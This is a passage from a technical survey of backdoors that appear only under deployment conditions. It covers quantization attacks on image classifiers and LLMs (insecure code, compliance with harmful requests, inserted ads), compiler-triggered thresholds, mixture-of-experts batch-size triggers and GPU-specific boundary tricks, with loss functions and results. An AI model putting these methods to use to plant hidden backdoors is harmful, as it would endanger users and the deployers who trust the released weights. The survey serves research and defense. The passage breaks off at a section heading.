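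The narrowest version of the attack makes the network misclassify a single chosen picture. Hong and colleagues tried it on ten pictures per network. With VGG16 at 8 bits, all ten got the attacker's label, and overall accuracy stayed at its full-precision level of 85.6%. The attack was less reliable on other networks. With MobileNetV2, only one of the ten pictures got the attacker's label at 8 bits, although all ten did at 4 bits. With ResNet18, nine of ten did at 8 bits, but two of the ten already had the wrong label in full precision. An ordinary test set will almost never include the chosen picture, so this backdoor is as hard to find as one with an input trigger.

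### Language models: keeping each weight inside its interval

Quantization is also the only trigger in most attacks on language models. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) simplified the two-step idea of Ma and colleagues enough to work on models with billions of weights.

The attacker first fine-tunes a model until it behaves badly in both full precision and quantized form. Next, the attacker quantizes the model and calculates, for every weight, the interval of full-precision values that would round to the same result. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the full-precision model on good behaviour using projected gradient descent, which moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end after each training step. The released model behaves well in full precision, but quantizing it produces the same malicious quantized model as before.

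The intervals are easy to calculate for simple quantizers. Such a quantizer divides the weights into blocks, takes the largest absolute value in a block as the scale s, divides every weight by s, and rounds the result to the nearest of a fixed list of levels a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A weight that rounds to level a_j can move between

s × (a_{j−1} + a_j) / 2 and s × (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

without rounding to a different level. The largest weight in each block has to stay fixed, because changing it would change s and with it all the other intervals.

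To cover a second quantizer, the attacker restricts each weight to values that lie in both intervals. For example, a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.4 on a grid with a spacing of 0.4, and it can move between 0.2 and 0.6. A grid with a spacing of 0.5 requires it to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so with both grids it can move only between 0.25 and 0.6. Egashira and colleagues used this method to release one model that was malicious under three quantizers in the Transformers library: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits for most weights, and two 4-bit formats, FP4 and NF4.

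The table shows some of the results. The evaluation used ordinary coding tasks and instructions, with no special words in them.

| Model and behaviour | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b: code without detected vulnerabilities | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2b: refuses a harmless request | 0.73% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2b: mentions McDonald's | 0.13% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |

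The unaltered StarCoder-3b wrote secure code in 70.5% of cases, so the attacked model looked safer than the original until someone quantized it. The coding tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the attackers had trained on, so the 2.8% is not an estimate for code in general. The attack also worked on Phi-3-mini, despite that model's safety training. The attacked Phi-3-mini mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its answers in full precision and 72.3% under LLM.int8().

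Egashira and colleagues found by experiment that the intervals left enough room for a well-behaved model, though nothing guarantees this. The amount of room varied between models. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, which makes its scale larger and its intervals nearly twice as wide. The gap in code security between the two formats reached 80 percentage points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1b.

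The attack also depends on the intervals. When Egashira and colleagues ran the final step on StarCoder-1b without them, the good behaviour carried over to the quantized models and the gap disappeared. With them, the smallest gap was 53 percentage points, and the step took 84 minutes instead of 66. The method therefore takes little time for anyone who can already fine-tune such a model.

### GGUF files

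The calculation does not work for the k-quants, the most common GGUF formats, which store each weight in roughly two to six bits. The software searches for the scale and offset that minimize the overall rounding error in each small group of weights. Moving one weight can change the scale for its neighbours, so a weight no longer has an exact interval of its own.

In their 2025 attack, Egashira and colleagues replace the exact intervals with an approximation. They quantize the malicious model and allow each weight to move only towards its own rounded value. For example, a weight of 0.26 that rounds to 0.5 can rise as far as 0.5 but cannot fall. They also freeze the weights that most influence the scales. Some of the remaining weights still round to a different value, but too few to remove the bad behaviour.

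A version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) built for the 4-bit format Q4_K_M wrote secure code in 99.9% of tests in full precision and 20.0% once quantized. In a separate version, quantization raised the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's from 0.6% to 86.9%. Quantization also made instruction-tuned models comply with more harmful requests. Qwen2.5 (3 billion weights) complied with 8.0% of them in full precision and 93.7% in Q4_K_M, and it hardly ever refused a harmless request in either format.

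The approximate intervals make it harder for an attacker to cover several formats, because they do not overlap if one format rounds a weight up and another rounds it down. Egashira and colleagues widened the intervals by a rule of thumb and built a single Llama model for nine k-quant formats. Its code was secure in 100% of tests in full precision and in 11% to 44% after quantization, depending on the format. Rates for the McDonald's version varied more, from 24% to 86%.

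Because the search in GGUF quantization takes time, volunteers often convert a popular model once and upload the result for others. A volunteer who converts a compromised model unknowingly passes on the backdoor, so a deployer who downloads a GGUF file needs to know both who converted it and where the full-precision original came from.

### The attacks of 2026

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, kept the exact intervals and changed the training. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the desired response more likely. Contrastive training also makes the opposite response to the same prompt less likely. When they train the bad behaviour, the main part of their objective is

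max(0, α × H − β × B + m)

where H is the cross-entropy of the harmful response and B that of the benign one. It reaches zero only when the harmful response is more likely than the benign one by a margin that m sets. To restore good behaviour in full precision, they swap H and B. They cover LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, and report success rates of up to 86.00% for needless refusals, 97.69% for complying with harmful requests and 92.40% for inserting advertisements.

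Seo, Park and Park reran this contrastive attack and the 2024 one on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights. After quantization, the inserted content appeared in 16% to 38% of answers with the 2024 method and 55% to 99% with the contrastive method. Rates of compliance with harmful requests were closer, at 82% to 89% with the 2024 method and 88% to 92% with the contrastive method. The contrastive attack was sometimes less well hidden in full precision. One Qwen2.5 model trained with it still complied with 15% of harmful requests before quantization, compared with none under the 2024 method.

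*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) exploits the scale itself instead of using narrow intervals. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.35 and the 4-bit grid has levels from −7 to 7, the spacing is 0.05 and a weight of 0.2 is stored as four steps. If the attacker adds one weight of 7 to the block, the spacing becomes 1 and every weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude rounds to zero. An attacker can therefore choose which weights quantization sets to zero. In a model that has learned some bad behaviour, these can be the weights that suppress it, so the model behaves well until it is quantized.

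Many modern quantizers share this sensitivity to outliers. The attack works against AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I-quant formats, all of which use sample data to reduce the damage from rounding. Earlier attacks did not work consistently against these methods.

*AGENTQ* extended the interval method to models that call outside tools, and combined quantization with an input trigger. Applying the 2024 method directly produced models that could no longer write a valid tool call once quantized, so software would have rejected their output before it did any harm. Liu and Yan, who built AGENTQ, therefore left the layers most responsible for formatting unchanged. Each model targets INT8, NF4 and FP4 at once. None of the full-precision models made the attacker's call on the test inputs. In the format most favourable to the attacker, the quantized models made it in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the model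 and the task. The rate could be lower in the other two formats.

### When the victim picks another quantizer

The table lists the quantizers for which each group built its attack.

| Attack | Quantizers covered |
|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Integer formats from 8 down to 4 bits |
| Ma and colleagues | 8-bit converters in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | LLM.int8(), FP4, NF4 |
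| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Nine GGUF k-quants |
| Song and colleagues | LLM.int8(), FP4, NF4 |
| *Widening the Gap* | AWQ, GPTQ, GGUF I-quants |
| *AGENTQ* | INT8, NF4, FP4 |

An attack can fail in number formats it doesn't target because the repaired weights no longer round to the same values as the malicious ones. Suppose a weight of 0.7 produces the bad behaviour and the attacker's repair lowers it to 0.3. Rounding to multiples of 0.5 turns both values into 0.5, so the bad behaviour returns. If the format rounds to multiples of 0.1 instead, the repaired weight stays at 0.3 and the bad behaviour does not return.

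Dardini and colleagues measured this with two translation models that they had altered to swap "enemy" and "ally" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. They built the attack for INT8 only and then quantized the models in other ways. The table shows the share of these terms that the models swapped.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
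| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Whether the attack survives depends on where each format's rounding thresholds lie in relation to the repaired weights. The number of bits doesn't determine it, since the last three columns are all 4-bit formats. The low figure for M2M100 in NF4 needs some caution, because some of the missing reversals may be failed translations. In that format, the model scored only 8.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 35.4 for NLLB-200.

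In a second experiment, the same group gave two small language models a political slant that appeared after INT8 quantization. The slant disappeared completely in NF4. In the other two 4-bit formats, it disappeared in one model and nearly disappeared in the other. But an attacker can make a backdoor more likely to work in another format. When Dardini and colleagues left the word embeddings and the output layer of NLLB-200 out of the repair, the rate in NF4 rose from 46.3% to 71.8% and the rate in INT8 hardly changed. The same step had little effect on M2M100.

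Victims had less protection when the model was an image classifier. Some quantizers use one scale for a whole layer, and others use a separate scale for each channel, a smaller group of weights within the layer. Hong and colleagues found that an attack built for per-channel scales worked against both kinds of quantizer, while one built for a single scale failed against per-channel quantizers. PyTorch and TensorFlow support per-channel scales by default, so an attacker who follows the defaults gets an attack that works against both kinds.

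At 8 bits, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time against two quantizers that remove outliers to limit rounding damage. A third quantizer, OMSE, which chooses its scales to minimize rounding error, cut the success rate to 25%. With OMSE's clipping of intermediate values turned off, the rate went back up to 88%.

In the GGUF study, Egashira and colleagues also aimed their approximate intervals at other 4-bit quantizers instead of GGUF. The insecure-code attack worked about as well on HQQ as on GGUF, with 13.0% of the code secure after quantization, compared with 12.5% for GGUF. On GPTQ, 42.6% of the code was secure, down from 96.0% in full precision. The McDonald's attack almost completely failed on both HQQ and GPTQ, with rates of 1.3% and 1.1%. The victim always used the quantizer that the attacker had targeted, so the results show which quantizers the 2025 method could attack,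 but not what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong one.

Choosing an unusual quantizer can therefore stop an attack, but a deployer can't know in advance that it will, since the attack in one released model may work in many formats. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't know the victim's quantization settings and publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users attach to an existing model to give it a new skill. The bad behaviour appears when the user quantizes the existing model, even if that model is unaltered and came from a trustworthy source.

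## Compilation or batch size as the trigger

Quantization can move a weight by half a grid step, which gives an attacker a large change to exploit. Compilation that keeps the same number format typically changes a classifier's outputs by less than a millionth. Chen and colleagues showed that even this small change is enough to create a backdoor that has practically no effect before compilation but afterwards responds to almost every image containing the trigger patch.

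### What a compiler changes

A deep-learning compiler first simplifies the model's operations. If part of a formula contains only constants, the compiler computes that part in advance. If one operation directly follows another, the compiler often fuses the two so the processor doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back. For example, ONNX Runtime can fuse a convolution with the addition after it by folding the added constant into the convolution's bias, the number a layer adds to each weighted sum.

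The compiler then generates low-level code for each operation and decides how to divide the work. One core might add four terms as ((a + b) + c) + d. With two cores, each adds one pair, and the sum becomes (a + b) + (c + d).

ONNX Runtime's documentation describes its basic rewrites as "semantics-preserving". That is true for real numbers but only approximately true in floating point.

Compilers also have ordinary bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) attributes 13 of 23 code-generation bugs to numerical instability or mismatched precision, which make the compiled model's errors larger than they should be. A big difference between a model and its compiled version may therefore come from a bug or an attack.

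### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Chen and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a compiled model might be called equivalent to the original. M(x) stands for the original model's scores on input x, and C(x) for the compiled model's.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input, so all the scores match exactly.
- Decision equivalence: M and C give the same label for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
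- Observable decision equivalence: M and C give the same label for every input in a finite sample.

In a comparison of three compilers, semantic equivalence failed in all 18 combinations of network, compiler and processor. The largest deviation was about 4 × 10^−7, and the smallest reported deviations were around 10^−11. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 1 are about 10^−7 apart, so the smallest values are hard to explain for float32 logits of ordinary size, and the largest is a better guide to the size of the deviations.

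All 18 combinations passed the third test, but finding no changed labels in 100 images is compatible with a true rate of label changes of up to about 3%. When Chen and colleagues later ran full test sets of 10,000 images through untampered networks, compilation changed as many as six labels. Decision equivalence therefore also fails, even without tampering, but too rarely for a sample of 100 images to show it reliably.

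### Turning a rounding difference into a switch

The attack on the compiled model also needs an input trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image. It starts by splitting the network in two at its first activation function, the step that makes a layer's output nonlinear. ReLU, a common activation function, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It therefore treats two nearly equal values differently if they are on opposite sides of zero.

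The attacker first adjusts the patch's pixels until they push values in the first part of the network well above any that ordinary images produce. The attacker then runs ordinary and patched images through both the original and compiled versions of that part, looking for a threshold that only patched images in the compiled version exceed. Subtracting this threshold from the layer's bias makes ReLU cut off exactly at the threshold.

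Suppose that ordinary images never push a certain unit above 5 and that the patch pushes it to about 8. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.00000095 apart. If the compiled program's result is two such steps higher than the original's, the attacker can set the threshold one step above 8:

| Input and program | Value of the unit | After subtracting the threshold | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
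| Ordinary image, either program | at most 5 | at most −3 | 0 |
| Patched image, original program | 8.00000000 | −0.00000095 | 0 |
| Patched image, compiled program | 8.00000191 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |

The unit is now on in one case and off in the other three. Its output is still tiny, so the later layers have to enlarge it. Ten layers that each multiply it by 4.6 would turn it into about 4, which is enough to change many predictions. When the unit is off, its output is zero, so the multiplication has no effect.

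The same threshold works for every photograph, probably because each filter in the first layer of these networks covers only a few neighbouring pixels. A filter that lies entirely inside the patch receives the same numbers whatever the rest of the picture shows, so its rounding difference is also the same.

In the last step, the attacker retrains the second part of the network. With M₁ and C₁ for the original and compiled first parts (including the threshold), M₂ for the second part, x′ for an image with the patch, y for the correct label and t for the attacker's label, training minimizes

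L = CE(M₂(M₁(x)), y) + CE(M₂(C₁(x)), y) + CE(M₂(M₁(x′)), y) + CE(M₂(C₁(x′)), t)

The first three terms train the model to output the correct label, and the last trains it to output the attacker's label. A compiled program usually lacks the functions needed for training, so the attacker trains the second part in its uncompiled form. This works because the second part behaves almost identically in both forms given the same input. The attacker needs the compiler only to record the first part's outputs.

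### How well the attack works

Chen and colleagues built the backdoor into six image classifiers, targeting PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU. The table shows the share of patched test images that received the attacker's label, as a range across the six combinations of compiler and processor.

| Network and dataset | Before compilation | After compilation |
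|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.4–10.8% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 9.7–10.0% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 1.0–1.1% | 99.94–99.98% |
| ResNet34, Tiny ImageNet | 0.6–1.9% | 99.9–100% |
| ResNeXt29, Tiny ImageNet | 0.6–1.1% | 96.6–100% |

Random guessing would give 10%, 1% and 0.5% on the three datasets, so the patch has almost no effect before compilation. Four backdoor detectors also gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean models.

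On ordinary images, the backdoored networks were 0.3 to 3 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. A deployer would notice this only by comparing the network with a clean version of it. Compilation changed at most nine labels in 10,000 on these images, compared with six for the clean networks, so counting changed labels on an ordinary test set would not distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.

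The attack also worked with two other compilers, TensorRT and MLIR, and with patches of several sizes in any corner of the image. It worked on text classifiers too, where the input trigger was an added sentence or code comment. It was more successful in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit, as expected of an attack that depends on rounding. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since built backdoors of this kind into larger language models.

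An ablation using the ConvNet on CIFAR-10 shows why the threshold matters. An ablation leaves out parts of a method to see what each contributes.

| Steps used | Success before compilation | Success after compilation | Accuracy on ordinary images after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.8% | 100% | 87.7% |
| No optimized patch | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| No threshold | 66.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
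| No retraining | 7.6% | 6.7% | 37.6% |

Without the threshold, the second part of the network receives nearly the same numbers whether or not the first part is compiled, but it is trained to output a different label in each case. This produces an ordinary backdoor that works about two thirds of the time in both the compiled and uncompiled models, so testing the uncompiled model with the patch would expose it.

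The success rate varied widely when the deployer used a different compiler from the one the attacker had prepared for. A VGG19 prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU reached 100% in all six settings, but other models did not transfer as well. Backdoors transferred to CPU settings more often than to GPU settings.

An attacker can also deliberately prevent the transfer. Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that only PyTorch's compiler on the GPU would exceed, and treated the other five settings as if they were uncompiled. The backdoor worked on 99.79% of patched images in the chosen setting and stayed at chance level, 10.8%, in the others. Testing a compiled model can therefore miss the backdoor if the test uses another compiler, or the same compiler on a CPU.

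These experiments varied the patch, the precision and the compiler, but not the batch size. Because batch size also affects rounding, a threshold only a step or two wide might fail on a server that uses a different batch size. An attacker would have to test for this failure, but it isn't a reliable defense for deployers.

### Label changes that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues searched 100 popular public models for patterns that change an image's label when the model is compiled, and found them in 31. They used PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and started from 100 ImageNet photographs. After adjusting a photograph so that compiling the model changed its label, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, a few at a time, as long as at least 80% of the resulting images still changed label.

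They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, which is much larger than the patch in the planted attack. In one example, they could remove 25,373 pixels. If that image had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, about half of it had to stay fixed.

The 80% figure is surprising because replacing half of a picture with random values would normally change the margin by far more than a millionth. Either the replaced pixels had almost no influence on the two leading logits, or the compiled models deviated more on these images than in the first experiment. A compiler bug could cause such deviations.

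An input like this can arguably be called a backdoor because it has the same effect. Someone who knows the pattern can submit a picture that passes in the checked configuration but gets another label in the deployed one. The pattern is also reusable to some extent, since 80% of the random variants work.

The argument against calling natural triggers backdoors is stronger. A person puts a backdoor into a model, and nobody put one into these models. Möller and colleagues similarly distinguish an input that the attacker selects in advance from inputs that numerical errors happen to affect. Natural triggers fall somewhere in between, since the model is unaltered but someone deliberately searches for the input. They most resemble the altered images that expose disagreements between linear algebra libraries, and a better name for them is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed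 to cause an error. The planted backdoor also makes the model give any image with a small patch a label of the attacker's choice, whereas a natural trigger only has to switch the result between two nearly tied classes.

The name affects what a deployer should do. Replacing the supplier removes a planted backdoor, but a model from an honest supplier may have natural triggers too. The result also doesn't show that the other 69 models lack triggers, because the search covered one compiler on one machine and started from only 100 photographs.

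### Batch size and full experts

The batch-size trigger of Zou and colleagues depends on the limit on how many image patches each expert accepts. A router decides which few experts process each patch. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, which introduced one of the two designs that Zou and colleagues attacked, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) set the limit at

B = round(k × N × P × C / E)

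where k is the number of experts that process each patch, N the number of images in the batch, P the number of patches per image, E the number of experts and C the capacity ratio. A connection around the layer carries any patches beyond the limit forward without that expert's contribution.

With eight experts, two per patch, and 196 patches per image, a router that spreads the patches evenly sends each expert 49 per image. At C = 1.05, each expert has room for 51 patches in a batch of one image and 6,586 in a batch of 128, which is still about 51 per image. The limit grows with the batch, so a large batch doesn't by itself fill the experts. At C = 0.3, each expert has room for only about 15 patches per image, so most of the 49 skip the expert at any batch size.

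The attacker therefore has to make C depend on the batch size. Zou and colleagues first train an early layer of experts to respond to an input trigger, a bright square in the corner of the picture. They then train a deeper layer, the neutralizer, to cancel that response by matching the outputs of a clean model. They keep the neutralizer's router fixed so that it cannot learn to compensate for missing patches, and they stop training before the neutralizer becomes too robust.

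Finally, they supply code that keeps C at about 0.8 for batches of up to 32 images and lowers it to about 0.3 for batches of 128 (0.2 in one case). The code also makes a full expert drop the patches with the highest router scores first.

The attack works as follows on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, and on German traffic signs, which have 43.

| Model and dataset | Success, batch of 32 or less | Success, batch of 128 | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model |
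|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 8.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| V-MoE, traffic signs | 8.4% | 81.6% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Swin-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 3.1% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Swin-MoE, traffic signs | 8.5% | 76.1% | 95.6% | 95.0% |

The backdoor is less well hidden than the compiler attack. A success rate of 8.9% with 100 classes is well above chance, so an inspector who knew the square could notice the effect even in small batches.

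Zou and colleagues also varied the capacity ratio while keeping the batch at 64 images. The table shows the success rates on ImageNet-100 with the usual dropping order and the attacker's order.

| Capacity ratio | V-MoE, usual order | V-MoE, attacker's order | Swin-MoE, usual order | Swin-MoE, attacker's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 8.9% | 14.8% | 3.1% | 34.3% |
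| 0.5 | 36.8% | 55.3% | 16.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.3 | 69.4% | 87.0% | 42.0% | 83.6% |

The figures for a capacity ratio of 0.8 in the usual order and 0.3 in the attacker's order match the main results for small and large batches. At a given ratio and order, changing the batch size did not affect the reported success rates. The trigger is the serving configuration, which the supplied code sets according to the batch size. The same code could lower the ratio in response to anything else it can read, such as the date.

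Making every machine round identically would not stop the attack, because it removes an expert's whole contribution instead of altering the contribution's last digits. A deployer can remove most of the effect by setting the capacity ratio to 1.05 and restoring the usual dropping order, but this requires more computation.

Zou and colleagues argue that the settings look innocent because Riquelme and colleagues recommend a low capacity ratio to save computation. That holds for the ratio, but the original method keeps the most important patches when space runs short. Dropping those patches first saves no more computation than dropping the least important ones, so there is reason to be suspicious if a supplier's code does it.

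Chen and colleagues' threshold method could in principle also exploit rounding differences between batch sizes, since it requires only two computations that round differently in a predictable way.

A model's result for one input can depend on the content of the other inputs in the batch as well as their number. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), an attacker fills the experts with chosen inputs, which displaces another input in the same batch and changes its result, even though the model has no backdoor. The attack worked at capacity ratios of 0.8 and 1.6 and failed at 2 and above.

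In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues altered a model's structure so that one user could read or replace the output meant for another user in the same batch. They also scanned public models for similar leaks and found more than 200 in which inputs affected one another by accident. The cause was dynamic quantization, which chooses the rounding scale from the values being processed, so one extreme input can change how the model rounds the other inputs in the batch.

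## The processor as the trigger

Two GPUs can run the same model file with the same number format and batch size and still produce logits that differ in the last digit. A backdoor triggered by the processor alone has to rely on this difference. It can change the predicted class only when the top two classes are almost tied, and researchers first exploited it by searching unaltered models for inputs that produce such near-ties.

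### Inputs that identify a processor

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, wanted to use a prediction to identify the machine that made it. A cloud customer could use this to check that the provider is using the hardware they pay for. They ran three image classifiers on nine CPU set-ups and compared the confidences, which are logits converted into shares that add up to 1. Grouping the set-ups whose outputs matched bit for bit gave four groups for the smallest network and six for each of the other two.

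If a service returns only a label, these differences are normally invisible. The group therefore looked for boundary samples, images whose two highest confidences are so close that the processor decides which one wins. Their search starts from an ordinary test image and repeats one step:

new image = old image + c × α × d × sign(g)

The gradient g shows which way to change each pixel to make the correct label less likely. The step size α is fixed, and d is the gap between the two highest confidences. The sign c is +1 while the classifier gives the correct label and −1 otherwise. The image moves back and forth across the decision boundary, in smaller steps as d shrinks.

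One CIFAR-10 image treated this way was labelled a "cat" on an Intel processor, by a lead of 0.00000006, and a "dog" on an AMD processor, by 0.0000005. The search was unreliable. In batches of 100 images, the label differed between machines for 48% of handwritten digits, 12% of clothing pictures and 3% of CIFAR-10 images.

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, then tried to single out one of four processor types. They brought each image close to a tie between labels on a local machine, then used predictions and gradients from the cloud machines to place it between those machines' decision boundaries. This worked for 70.5% of 400 clothing images and 28.25% of 400 CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, they found no boundary sample in a reasonable time.

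In one example, the classifier was originally 95.59% confident that a picture showed a shirt. After changes too small to notice, it still labeled the picture a shirt on an AMD processor, with 50.00011% confidence, and on four newer Intel generations. On two older Intel generations, it labeled the picture a coat, with 49.99996% confidence. Most of the label flips were between classes that look alike, such as shirts and coats or airplanes and ships.

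Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, extended the search to GPUs. They altered each image to lower the confidence score computed on each GPU for the label produced on the other. They could distinguish an H100 from an RTX 8000, but not an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, because those two belong to the same generation and compute identical results. Their methods detected no difference between versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, on the same hardware. Batch size affected the outputs so much that each common size needed its own analysis.

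An attacker who uses a processor as a trigger faces the same constraints. No input can distinguish two processors that compute identically, and a prediction made for one batch size may not hold for another.

### Inputs that split two libraries

The boundary samples in *iNNformant* stopped working when rounded to 8-bit pixels, so they could not be saved as ordinary image files. In their 2025 study of linear algebra libraries, Möller and colleagues therefore accepted only valid 8-bit images. They call an image a Chimera example if it gets conflicting labels under different libraries.

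Their search assigns each library a different target label. At every step, it rounds the image to valid pixel values, calculates how to move it towards each library's target, and averages the two directions. Because the two targets oppose each other, the image stays near the boundary. When Möller and colleagues instead rounded the image only to check whether the search had succeeded, they found less than half as many Chimera examples for CPU libraries on CIFAR-10.

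Four of the six libraries ran on the same Intel processor, so any disagreement among them came from software alone. For the ImageNet classifier, the search succeeded on 27% to 35% of starting images for pairs of these four. The success rates on two smaller datasets help to explain why every attempt succeeded when one library was Nvidia's:

| Dataset and network | Two CPU libraries | Nvidia's library and a CPU library |
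|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures, fully connected network | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 9–18% | 95–96% |

Möller and colleagues attribute the jump on CIFAR-10 to convolution. PyTorch appears to use the same convolution code with every CPU library but different code on the GPU. The GPU library made little difference for the clothing network, which has no convolutions.

They also tested the boundary-sample method on the same problem. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 1.41% of the time between CPU libraries, compared with 13.61% for their own search, and 67.38% of the time between a CPU and a GPU library, compared with 95.26% for their own search.

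Möller and colleagues added random changes of a known size to each Chimera example and checked whether the libraries still disagreed. Almost all the examples had nearby inputs that also made the libraries disagree. Between CPU libraries, the region of disagreement rarely extended beyond 100 float32 steps. On CIFAR-10 with the GPU library, some regions extended to about 100,000 steps. For pixel values just above 0.5, that is wider than the gap between two neighbouring 8-bit values.

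All these methods leave the model unmodified and require someone to alter the input. This limits the attacker to inputs they can change, and it leaves behind an altered picture. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, which Möller and colleagues posted in January 2026, instead uses an ordinary photograph and has the attacker change the model until its decision boundary passes close to that photograph.

### Moving the boundary to a photograph

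The attacker chooses a photograph and runs it on one GPU. Let y be the logits it produces there, t the photograph's original label, θ the model's current weights and θ₀ its original weights. Training then minimizes

L = α × L_tie + β × L_label + γ × L_near

where α, β and γ set how much each part counts, and

L_tie = highest logit − second-highest logit

L_label = max(0, highest logit among the other classes − y_t)

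L_near = ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_tie is zero when the two leading classes tie exactly, and L_label is zero as long as no other class has a higher logit than the original label. L_near, which keeps the model close to the original, is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

Suppose the road-sign classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign a logit of 9 for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit". L_tie is 2 and L_label is 0, so training lowers the "stop" logit and raises the "speed limit" logit. If training overshoots and produces 7.9 and 8.1, both terms equal 0.2 and both push "stop" back up. The photograph ends up very close to the boundary, with the loss favoring the correct side.

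None of the three terms measures accuracy on other pictures, and L_near limits the damage only indirectly. The attacker therefore also measures each version's performance and discards any that falls below 95% of the original model's. Moving one picture to the boundary need not affect other pictures much, because small changes to millions of weights can add up to a large change in that one picture's logits.

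### Trying copies until two GPUs disagree

The top two labels for the photograph now have nearly equal scores, but both GPUs may still choose the same one. Training can't easily make them choose differently, because the software calculates gradients from the model's formula, which is the same for both GPUs. The gradients therefore give no useful direction for increasing the difference between the GPUs' results. That difference comes from rounding and changes unpredictably as the weights change.

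Möller and colleagues therefore use trial and error. They make a few hundred slightly different copies of the model, run the photograph through each copy on both GPUs, and look for a copy whose label differs between the two. They create the copies in two ways.

One way is to reorder hidden units, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two consecutive layers and P is a matrix that shuffles the units, then

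(W₁P)(P⁻¹W₂) = W₁W₂

P shuffles the columns of W₁, and its inverse P⁻¹ shuffles the rows of W₂ to match. An activation function between the layers doesn't interfere, because it treats each unit separately. The paper's equation has P to the left of W₁, which would generally change the product.

In exact arithmetic, the shuffled model is the same model. In floating point, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. Suppose four hidden units contribute 100,000,000, −100,000,000, 1 and 1 to an output, so the exact sum is 2. One GPU adds the numbers one after another, and the other adds two pairs and then combines them. In float32, they get these results:

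| Order of the units' contributions | One after another | In two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000, −100,000,000, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000,000, 1, 1, −100,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The GPUs give different results only with the second order. Real networks rarely contain numbers this extreme, so the results usually differ in the last digits, but the attacker has many orders to choose from, since ten hidden units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

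The other way is to flip a few of the bits that store the weights. This changes the model even in exact arithmetic, but often only slightly. Flipping the last fraction bit of a float32 weight of 0.02 changes it by about 0.000000002. Flipping an exponent bit can make a weight enormous, and the performance check removes copies whose performance drops too much after such a flip.

If none of the copies gives different predictions on the two GPUs, the attacker moves the boundary again and makes a new set. A few rounds were enough in the experiments.

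The table continues the road-sign example with invented numbers. For logits just above 8, a gap of roughly 0.000001 is a single float32 step.

| Model | "Stop", GPU 1 | "Speed limit", GPU 1 | "Stop", GPU 2 | "Speed limit", GPU 2 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.00000000 | 7.00000000 | 9.00000095 | 7.00000048 | stop on both |
| Boundary moved | 8.00000095 | 8.00000000 | 8.00000191 | 8.00000095 | stop on both |
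| Successful copy | 8.00000095 | 8.00000000 | 8.00000000 | 8.00000095 | stop on GPU 1, speed limit on GPU 2 |

In the original model, the margin of 2 is about two million times as large as the rounding step, so the difference between the GPUs' results doesn't affect the label. Moving the boundary reduces the margin to one step. The label still doesn't change in the second row, because GPU 2 raises both logits by the same amount. In the successful copy, GPU 2 lowers "stop" by one step and raises "speed limit" by one. This shifts the gap between them by two steps, which is more than the margin, so the label changes.

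### How often the attack works

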